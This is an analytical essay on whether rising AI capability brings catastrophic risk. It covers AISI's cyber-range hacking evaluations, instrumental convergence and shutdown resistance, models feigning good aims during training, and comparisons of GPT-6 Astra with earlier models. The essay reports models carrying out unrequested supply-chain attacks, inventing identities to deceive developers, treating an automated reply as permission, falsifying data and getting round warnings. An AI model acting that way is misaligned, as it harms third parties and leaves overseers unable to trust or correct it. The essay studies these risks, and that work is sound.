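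Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they expect slow change in an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The essay distinguishes three stages: inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a breakthrough in one may not speed up the others. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite earlier technologies such as electricity, which spread slowly and uncertainly, and they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. Ho's emails illustrate one possible reason for the delay. To automate them fully, an office might have to record its conversations and decide who may see the recordings, which would take longer than installing a better model.

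One forecaster's record supports the distinction between predicting AI's capabilities and predicting their consequences. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made predictions about the next five years of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about society mostly went wrong, which he has conceded.

Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that a long causal chain connects capability to impact. They call this a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological, and they are right. It can't by itself support a forecast of decades, because a chain with many links may still take only a few weeks. Their claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, is too simple. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents it was testing had taken unsanctioned action against real people and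 organisations. How quickly capability turns into power has to be measured, and the best measurements so far come from software and hacking.

### More code, few more users

Programmers adopted AI early, and their work leaves records at every stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used those records to follow more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who began using an AI tool with a similar developer who had been equally active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They studied three generations of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that work alongside the programmer; and agents that complete a task on their own.

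The average developer who had adopted all three made 180 per cent more "commits", the bundles of changes that programmers save as they go. The amount of raw code rose by much more than that, and the amount of finished software by much less.

| Measure | With all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
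| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. AI writes the code, but people still have to review it, fit it into a product and decide to release it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. A simplified version of their model shows what that implies. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort at the next stage, both starting at 1 and equally important at the start. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

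Y = (½X^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3).

If X rises to 2.8 while H stays at 1, output increases by 24 per cent. Even if X becomes infinite, output increases by only 26 per cent. Once reviewers have more code than they can handle, additional code adds almost nothing to output, however good the model that wrote it.

The effect on users was weaker still. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps had appeared since mid-2025 in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown in any of them, and a rising share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

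This is good evidence that a large gain in capability can produce a small gain in results, but it does not show that the gain in results stays small. Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for all three tools together, so each generation of tools led to more releases. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, including the code AI developers write to build their next models.

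Human review is a safeguard as well as a bottleneck. A company could release more software by letting agents approve their own code, but then nobody would check what the agents had put in it. The figures from 2022 to 2026 come from a period when people still reviewed the code, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if people stopped.

### A network with no one guarding it

AISI's best-known test of hacking is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers in four sections. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the AI agent starts with no passwords. It has to find weaknesses, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

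AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the first complete attack in April. Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Other models soon succeeded, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model that AISI tested with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

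| Model | Result published | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026, updated August | 1 of 10 |

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four models whose developers keep the weights private had also completed the attack, the best in 7 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. But there is no longer any doubt that several models can complete the attack.

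The network is easier to attack than many real ones. The agent starts with access to it, whereas a real intruder must first get in. The designers made sure there is a route to the database. The network has no defenders or defensive software to stop the agent, and the agent isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access and told it to attack, but says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. In April AISI said it would build networks with active defences, but its list of posts on 25 November included no results from such a network.

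Other tests give some idea of how much defences help. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 as an attacker on simulated networks, with and without another AI defending them. On an undefended company network with 13 machines, it won in 4 hours 11 minutes in one session and only partly succeeded in another. When the defender was also Opus 4.6, the attacker still won, but it needed more than 12 hours and took full control of 6 machines instead of 11. Against a different defender, alias2-mini, it won in 4 hours 45 minutes. These are only a few runs, but they suggest that a strong defender can delay an attacker without necessarily stopping it.

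*AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tests a wider range of attacks, finds that current systems can exploit real flaws in websites and disguise malicious code to get past a computer's defences. But they are still far from reliable at complete attacks. Their results vary widely between runs, they go off course in long operations after a break-in, and they leave warning signs when under pressure from defences.

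AISI has also tested models on a real system, a working copy of its own research platform with the same monitoring as the original. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (2026) describes how AISI gave an agent the access of an ordinary researcher and told it to reach data that researchers shouldn't see. One model found a way to do this by combining five steps, for less than £150. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to assume other credentials. The exercise did not measure whether someone would act on an alert in time to stop the data being taken.

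### Attackers don't need customers

Anyone worried about catastrophe can reply that sales and software releases are the wrong things to count. The bottlenecks that Demirer and colleagues found are mostly places where somebody has to approve the work or want the product, and an attacker needs neither approval nor customers. Poor reliability also matters less to an attacker, who may be content with a method that fails nine times out of ten, even though a company couldn't sell an app that unreliable.

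Some evidence supports the reply that attackers don't have to wait for the economy to reorganise itself around AI. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* discusses a campaign, disclosed by Anthropic, in which a group used a model to run most of its intrusions. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, which targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, though it did not necessarily get into all of them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* adds that agents can now write and run the scripts an attack needs, so people with little technical skill can attempt one.

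The technology also reaches potential attackers within months rather than decades. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) finds that models anyone can download trail the best private ones at hacking by four to seven months. These models are also cheap to run. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the downloadable GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these three completed it, though other models have.

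The arithmetic of repeated attempts favours the attacker as long as failures have no consequences. A model that succeeds one time in ten will succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts with a probability of 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent. If each attempt cost $46, the average price of a success would be $460. But suppose that each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting a defender who shuts the attacker out for good. If p is the chance that any one attempt succeeds, the chance of ever succeeding is

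p / (p + d(1 − p)).

If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success (p), an attacker whom nobody is watching will get in eventually. If d, the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker shut out, is also 10 per cent, the attacker's chance of ever getting in falls to 53 per cent. If d is 50 per cent, it falls to 18 per cent. The two alarm systems on AISI's research platform show how much d can differ between defenders.

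The reply is therefore strongest for attackers who don't care whom they hit. They can try a thousand companies with poor security, and being shut out of one doesn't protect the next. The reply is much weaker for an attack on a particular, well-guarded target, where a few clumsy attempts may use up the only chance. It is weaker still when the harm requires machinery, materials or the cooperation of people who don't know what they are helping with. Attackers then face delays and refusals much like those that slow an honest business.

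Slow adoption isn't always reassuring, because defenders have to adopt AI too. When AISI had models search its platform's source code for flaws, the models produced a long list of supposedly serious ones, and AISI's most experienced engineers had to work out which were real. The need for human review, which also held back software releases, here delays repairs. An attacker needs only one real flaw and can test the candidates by trying them. If organisations take years to change how they handle security while attackers take months to get the latest models, the gap between capability and economic impact could make a harmful attack more likely.

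A successful attack is still far from lasting control. In Carlsmith's terms, the reply does more to support Damage than Disempowerment. An intruder who wants money or chaos may need to win only once, whereas a system that meant to keep power would have to keep defeating people who had noticed it and were trying to remove it. Reliability then matters a great deal. A hidden system with a 98 per cent chance of escaping notice each day, independent of other days, would have about a 1 in 1,600 chance of lasting a year. It would also depend on electricity, chips and repairs that people could withhold. Systems that people had already put in charge of power stations, supply chains and weapons would start from a far stronger position, and how soon people do that is a question about adoption after all.

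## From ability to aims: the theoretical arguments

A system that could take power from people might never try to. Carlsmith accounts for aims mainly in Difficulty, the premise that harmless systems are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones. Capability curves do little to support this premise. The usual support is philosophical and predates the charts of language models. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the two theses that most versions of the warning still rely on.

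### Almost any intelligence, almost any goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which works the same way whatever the end is. A superintelligence could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island or calculating digits of pi. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal, and a system with a strong desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

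Bostrom argues against the idea that a much wiser mind would also be kinder. Some philosophers think that anyone who fully understands what is right will be moved to do it, in which case a superintelligence might reason its way to goodness. Bostrom replies that his orthogonality thesis holds even if moral beliefs can motivate, because a strong enough desire could outweigh them, or a system could be a superb planner without ever acquiring them. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and so prefers agony next Tuesday to a slight ache on Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

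Under the orthogonality thesis, high capability implies neither malice nor benevolence. Bostrom says it might be possible to build a superintelligence that values human welfare, and "no less possible", and probably easier, to build one that values only the digits of pi. He adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and doesn't imply that any particular goal would be easy to install.

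Orthogonality is a claim about which combinations of skill and aim are possible, and it doesn't establish how likely each one is. Almost any adult height can go with almost any weight, yet tall people are usually heavier. Similarly, every combination of skill and aim could be possible even if more capable systems usually had better aims, or usually had worse ones. Orthogonality therefore doesn't fix the likelihood ratio between dangerous and benign worlds at 1, or at any other value. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the modest claim that hostile AI is possible and then proceeding as if they had shown it to be likely.

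### Why a chess robot would resist being switched off

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is meant to predict what a system would do when we don't know its final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He described several "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His favourite example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understands this argument, which very clever adults dispute furiously.

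Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation of the paper, extends the reasoning. The chess robot has a reason to take more computing power, because it would play better with it, and a reason to protect its goal, because it would play less chess if someone made it want to play draughts.

He also argues that self-improving systems will become more consistent in pursuing their goals. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle. A system that examined its own design would have reason to remove such inconsistencies. According to a theorem in economics, an agent without them behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

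Bostrom lists five means that would help with a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return without feeling an urge to do so.

The thesis applies only if the system's goal extends into the future and acquiring the means would help that goal more than hinder it. A system without advanced technology may gain nothing by hoarding materials, and one whose rivals have already taken everything may have nothing left to acquire. Bostrom's most alarming predictions, such as the colonisation of the reachable universe, are about a superintelligence with no serious competitors.

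Capability matters here, as it did not for orthogonality, because Bostrom expects a more intelligent agent to be better at recognising which means serve its ends. A weak chess program with the same goal as the robot would never work out that being unplugged would stop it from achieving that goal. Greater capability could therefore turn a harmless system into a threat if it already has a far-reaching goal that ignores human interests, but whether it has such a goal is a separate question.

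### From possible to probable

One argument that bad goals are likely is that they outnumber good ones. Yudkowsky imagines a map of all possible minds on which humanity is a tiny circle and most of the rest is alien to us. If building an AI system were like throwing a dart at this map, we would expect to miss the circle.

Developers don't choose AI systems at random. Most possible sequences of letters are gibberish, but that doesn't make the next book you open likely to be gibberish. Bostrom himself says that if designers can give a system a stable goal of their choosing, we can predict its aims from theirs. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that a system trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the countless other possible desires, but then sets this doubt about the counting argument aside. To conclude that harmful goals are probable, we need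 a reason to think that the way people build AI systems tends to produce them.

The main argument for expecting AI systems to have unintended aims concerns how they are trained. Developers repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a modern AI system to make behaviour they score highly more likely, rather than writing a goal into it. According to Grace's summary of the case for catastrophe, nobody knows how to give a system a specific goal, and there are theoretical reasons to expect machine learning to produce unintended goals.

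Imagine a company that trains a system to answer customers' questions, using ratings from human judges. The system might end up aiming to help customers, or it might end up aiming to get high ratings. While the judges reward only helpful answers, both aims lead to the same behaviour, T. If H is the aim of helping and R the aim of getting ratings, then P(T | H) and P(T | R) are both 1, and Bayes' rule gives

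P(R | T) / P(H | T) = P(R) / P(H).

If two different aims would lead a system to give the same good answers, a million more of those answers would not change the odds of which aim it has. This is why people say that training leaves a system's aims underdetermined.

The company could respond by looking for cases where the two aims favor different answers, such as a question to which a flattering falsehood would please the judges more than the truth. It could then reward the truth, which would begin to expose a system whose aim is to get ratings from careless judges. A third kind of system would be much harder to expose. It has some unrelated long-term aim, understands that it is in training, and gives good answers so that the company will release it without altering that aim. The orthogonality and convergence theses together imply that this hidden aim could be almost anything and that the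 system has a reason to protect it from being changed in training.

This kind of pretence takes skill, so in theory, the more capable a system is, the less we can learn about its aims from its good behaviour. Suppose we give a system a 20 per cent chance of having a bad aim, and it then behaves perfectly in training. If a badly motivated version would manage to keep up the pretence only one time in ten, the chance of a bad aim falls to about 2 per cent. If it would manage every time, the chance stays at 20 per cent.

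However, the argument doesn't explain where the 20 per cent came from. It shows that good behaviour in training can't rule out bad aims, but not that training usually produces them. It also doesn't establish whether bad aims become more common as capability rises, because a more capable system is better both at pretending and at learning what its developers want. Experiments are needed to find out whether misbehaviour in real systems increases with capability.

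### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for catastrophe relies on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". They reduce the case to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They say that intelligence in the first premise means something like human intelligence but greater, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. In the second it means only skill in reaching a given goal. If the word has different meanings in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

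Müller and Cannon then try giving "intelligence" one meaning throughout the argument. Programs that play chess and Go already far exceed human skill at pursuing a fixed goal, but they endanger no one because they can't consider anything outside the game. To become dangerous, such a program would have to think about things like electricity, opponents and off switches. Müller and Cannon imagine "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved AlphaGo. It is supposed to be able to think that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled reason why it could have the first thought but not the second.

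The challenge is a good one, but there is a principled line between thinking something and being moved by it. Some of the thoughts that Müller and Cannon list as inaccessible to the program are largely factual, such as the thought that world domination might cause suffering. People who worry about AlphaGo+++ can accept that it would know this. They need only suppose that the knowledge wouldn't change what it was trying to do, just as a confidence trickster understands that his victims will suffer and cheats them anyway.

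Müller and Cannon answer this repair by saying that moral insight without moral motivation would need its own defence. They also point out that people sometimes revise their goals after reflection. But refuting orthogonality would require showing that sufficiently intelligent beings must change their goals, and this shows only that intelligent beings can. People also reflect using values they already have, such as sympathy or a wish to be consistent. A system without those values might reflect at length and conclude that it should play more Go.

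Reflection would not guarantee safety either. Müller and Cannon note that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might reach that conclusion, though they don't advocate extinction themselves. They also accept that a highly capable system with only the narrower kind of intelligence could do very significant damage. Their objection is most useful against the assumption that a system's goals would stay fixed however intelligent it became. Even if "intelligence" had a single meaning throughout, the two premises they examine would show only that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible.

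### What an agent with random desires would do

A different objection applies even if systems have goals. Gallow points out that Bostrom moves from the claim that certain things would help an agent to the claim that the agent will probably pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his projects, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take to earn. Thorstad separates the same two claims in *What power seeking theorems do not show* to challenge the support for Carlsmith's Difficulty premise. That support relies partly on the claim that it is hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable.

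Gallow tests the second claim with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent and perfectly rational agent called Sia. We know nothing about her desires, which assign a number to every way the world might turn out. He represents our ignorance by drawing the numbers at random, independently of one another and with the same average for every world. Given any two options with different expected consequences, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. This holds even when the options are killing everyone and leaving them alone.

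With more than two options or a series of choices, Gallow does find three biases.

Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. If her desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of the values she might place on an act is proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …),

where the p's are the probabilities of the worlds the act could lead to. An act with one certain outcome scores 1, and an act with four equally likely outcomes scores ½. An act with a wider spread is more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. In a choice between one certain act and two acts with four equally likely outcomes each, she would choose the certain act about 40 per cent of the time and each of the others about 30 per cent.

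Sia is also more likely to keep her desires than to replace them. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or replace them with new desires that will make her choose *a*. There are three possible outcomes: keeping her desires and choosing *a*, keeping them and choosing *b*, and replacing them and choosing *a*. If she keeps her desires, she can pick the better of the first two. If the values of the three outcomes come from the same distribution, she will keep her desires two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. But Sia chooses before the change, based on the desires she has then, so she can still be more likely to keep them.

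Finally, she tends to choose acts that leave her more choices later. If she is offered a different one of ten prizes each day, and taking a prize ends the game, she will pass up the first prize nine times in ten because her favourite is probably among the rest.

None of this amounts to a desire for survival or resources. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again. The bias towards having more choices makes her more likely to play Russian roulette. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

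Gallow's result about pairs of options weakens the convergence thesis less than it might seem to. Suppose Sia has ten possible plans, nine of which start with acquiring money. Even if each plan is as likely as any other to beat a given rival, her best plan will start with acquiring money 90 per cent of the time. Much then depends on whether the real world contains many more good plans that start by acquiring resources than good plans that don't. In reply to a commenter, Gallow says that Sia would be drawn to such plans because there are more of them but put off because they are less predictable, and that he has no idea which effect would be stronger.

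The random desires are also strange. Someone who likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like a world with a million and one, but we can't infer Sia's feelings about the second from her feelings about the first. Some of Bostrom's examples, such as making as many paperclips as possible or calculating digits of pi indefinitely, are open-ended goals for which more is always better, so resources are much more obviously useful for them. Gallow agrees that his way of spreading probability over desires is the place to object, and asks his critics which distribution they would use instead.

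That depends on how training shapes desires, so his objection leads back to the argument from training. Some mathematical models are more favourable, such as the one Benson-Tilsen and Soares built in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, but Gallow notes that they generally ignore that an agent may care about how it gets what it wants. A system devoted to calculating pi might not want to spend time conquering the world. A system that wanted some power might also not want enough to destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues compare such a system to a state that seeks power but doesn't obliterate all its rivals, perhaps because it cares at least modestly about their people.

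### Vague goals and small errors

Grace questions whether future systems will have dangerous goals. An agent that consistently maximises something has a reason to control whatever could affect that thing, potentially including every resource in the universe. But a system can tend to bring about an outcome without taking every opportunity to do so. A thermostat tends to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and a cleverer one might also open the windows, but only one at the far end of the scale would build a large mining business to pay for better insulation.

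She imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of rules, such as walking north whenever it is in the hallway. It might tidy a house very reliably without looking for new ways to keep it tidy, let alone resisting anyone who wanted to switch it off.

Omohundro would expect a system like this to make itself more consistent if it could. Grace doubts that such repairs always work. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices a problem with its preference between oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. But it now prefers bananas to oranges, so its preferences are still circular. She also thinks customers would avoid a system that pursued its instructions too zealously, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to those who promote the company's success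 in unforeseen ways.

In one future Grace sketched in 2022, people mostly want systems that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture. That future looks less likely now that companies sell agents that carry out long tasks. Her distinction still holds, because an agent that works for hours on a user's request need not be maximising anything. But assuming that it isn't would be risky. Grace also says that humans, who are dangerous enough, may not be very far along the scale from thermostat to maximiser.

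Her other objection is that training may not need to be perfect to avoid catastrophe. Human values differ, and most of us wouldn't regard a future shaped by someone else's values as equivalent to extinction. A system's values may only need to be close enough to the ones its developers intended, but nobody knows how close that is.

Yudkowsky has argued that leaving out even one value, such as our dislike of boredom, could produce a future that endlessly repeats one pleasant moment. Grace answers that people leave things out when they write lists, whereas machine learning makes different mistakes. For example, image generators trained on photographs almost never leave the nose off a face, as a child drawing from memory may do.

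But a face generator only has to produce typical faces. A system that searched all possible futures for the one it rated highest might choose one far from anything in its training, where a small error had become large. The comparison is therefore more reassuring about systems that imitate people than about systems that optimise hard. Grace also concedes that if training produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share our values, its real values could be arbitrarily far from ours, and d could be enormous.

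A goal's time horizon also matters. A player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game has no reason to stop and get better at chess. Grace also exempts easily satisfied goals, but Bostrom doubts that modest goals are always safe. A system that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to check its count, since each check would make it slightly more certain. But it would do this only if checking had no downside it cared about and it had nothing better to do, so even a slight preference for stopping would prevent it.

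### The Butler and the Vandal

An imaginary system, the Butler, helps show what we could infer about aims from a capability curve. The Butler has the top score on every benchmark and acts only when asked. It translates a contract or designs a bridge, then stops. Gallow asks why a superintelligent system couldn't be like this, playing chess and directing air traffic without wanting anything. The public claim that machines want nothing is much stronger, since it means that every system is a Butler.

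The Butler and an equally skilled system with a secret plan would have the same capability curve, with scores rising to the top of the chart. Benchmarks consist of requests, so they measure what a system does when asked, but these two systems differ mainly in what they do the rest of the time.

A time-horizon chart is slightly more relevant. If someone gives the Butler a month-long task, switching it off on the third day would prevent it from succeeding. Convergence arguments are about goals that extend into the future, and longer horizons let people assign such goals. But a system that can stick to a long task could still let its owner interrupt it at any time, and a score for finishing the task wouldn't show whether it does.

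The Vandal is a mediocre system whose one fixed aim is to corrupt hospital records whenever it can. A chart of record scores would leave it out, because older systems have already done better. Yet if it made one attempt a day with a 1 per cent chance of success, and nobody was watching, it would have about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once within a year. The Butler might succeed nine times in ten, but it would try only if someone asked it to.

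The Vandal's clumsy failures would probably get it caught. Once its developers knew about its aim, a capability curve would be much more informative, because if later versions had the same aim and greater skill, each would be more dangerous than the last. But suppose the developers retrain it, and the next version scores much higher and leaves the hospital records alone. Retraining may have removed the aim, or the new version may still have it and be clever enough to wait. The higher score is compatible with both.

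## Whether misaligned behaviour grows with capability

Six widely used AI benchmarks contain 194,955 questions between them, of which 813 concern misalignment, 15 concern power-seeking, and none concern whether systems would collude with one another or could evade human oversight. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) got these figures by having a language model sort every question into the risk categories in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On propensities, the model's sorting agreed closely with that of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. The study left out tests of pure coding or mathematics, so its figures, if anything, overstate the share of benchmark questions that concern these risks.

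Most of the 813 come from philosophy exams, so they test whether a model knows theories of ethics, which is one more capability.

To learn whether misaligned behaviour grows with capability, researchers have to give models opportunities to misbehave and compare how often stronger and weaker models do so. Several groups have done this. Stronger models misbehaved more often in some comparisons and less often in others.

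### Wrong aims or a hot mess

A system with a wrong aim should go wrong in the same way each time, whereas a confused system should go wrong differently on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to find out which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve. They ran each task many times, usually at least 30, and split the model's error into two parts:

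error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how widely the results scatter around their average. Incoherence here means the share of the error that comes from variance.

A model might pass a programming task's single automatic check in 6 attempts out of 10. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its average score is 0.6, and its average squared distance from a perfect score is 0.4. Bias² is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and the other 0.24 is variance. Incoherence is variance's share of the error, 0.24 / 0.4, or 60 per cent.

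Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of downloadable models. The tasks included science questions, programming and questions designed to reveal dangerous attitudes. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Even among attempts at the same question, the longer half was much more incoherent than the shorter half, although about equally accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected.

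The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

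This is evidence against the assumption that a more capable system must be more single-minded. But incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the total amount of error. If the programming model improved to 9 passes out of 10, its bias² would fall from 0.16 to 0.01 and its variance from 0.24 to 0.09, yet its incoherence would rise from 60 to 90 per cent. With a single pass-or-fail check, incoherence always equals the pass rate. This arithmetic doesn't apply exactly to the comparison of model sizes, which used multiple-choice questions and a different formula, but there too a model can become more incoherent while both its bias and its variance fall. The result about longer reasoning is more robust because the two halves had similar accuracy.

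Bias also covers more than misalignment. A model that always gets the date of a battle wrong is biased in this sense but has no harmful aim.

Hägele and colleagues point out the main limit of their study, which is that the tasks had clear right answers and, they believe, the models' training had rewarded roughly the right things. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would get better at pursuing whatever the developers had actually rewarded. The customer-service system that learns to please its judges is an example of this, so the study neither strengthens nor weakens the main theoretical worry about training.

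### One pair of models, opposite results

Much of the evidence about successive models comes from comparing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the later GPT-6 Astra. Astra is far more capable, at least at hacking. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built without planting a route for the attacker to find. Astra took control of its target in every completed run, while Sol never did. The network had automated defences but nobody responding to alarms, and a configuration mistake also helped the agents. Even so, if misaligned behaviour rose with capability, we would expect more of it in Astra.

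Misaligned behaviour did grow with capability in one AISI test. AISI placed models in a simulated hacking challenge that was difficult, where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so no real system was at risk, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block attacks. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. The targets were outside the challenge, and nobody had asked the models to attack them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against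 accurate security reviews.

Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so some of the rise may come from capability. Capability probably doesn't explain all of it, because AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in general at a higher rate than the other two.

The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives earlier figures from AISI. Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The first rate, 12 per cent, is well below the 29.2 per cent, presumably because the test or the counting method changed between the two reports. The clearer instructions cut the rate thirtyfold, whereas moving from Sol to Astra raised it less than fivefold.

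Astra often requested permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning included that the reply was probably automated. Astra improved on Sol by requesting permission, but it sometimes attacked without a real answer despite having identified the need for one.

OpenAI's own tests mostly found the opposite. In one, OpenAI gave the models exceptionally hard hacking problems and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that they had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on this decoy in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. In other tests, a model encountered a warning or an access restriction during office work, or found a message board where other agents urged it to misbehave. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for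 deception and sabotage, gave the models a research task in which they might falsify data.

| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed an unrequested supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacked the decoy | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions from other agents | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
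| Caused an unauthorised or harmful outcome in office work | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified data labels | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |

The table doesn't give a fair average, since OpenAI chose most of the tests and was about to sell the model. But OpenAI reports that it built some of the tests after it finished training Astra, so it can't have trained the model on them directly, and Apollo's result came from an outside group. The decoy test, like AISI's, offered a forbidden shortcut to a model that was stuck on a hacking problem. A model can evidently respect the limits in one such situation and ignore them in another that looks much the same to us.

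The table also does not isolate the effect of capability. OpenAI changed its training data and grading to make Astra better behaved, and Astra's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. Astra therefore differs from Sol in both capability and training. A fall in misbehaviour might mean that more capable models behave better, or that this work outweighed a tendency for more capable models to behave worse.

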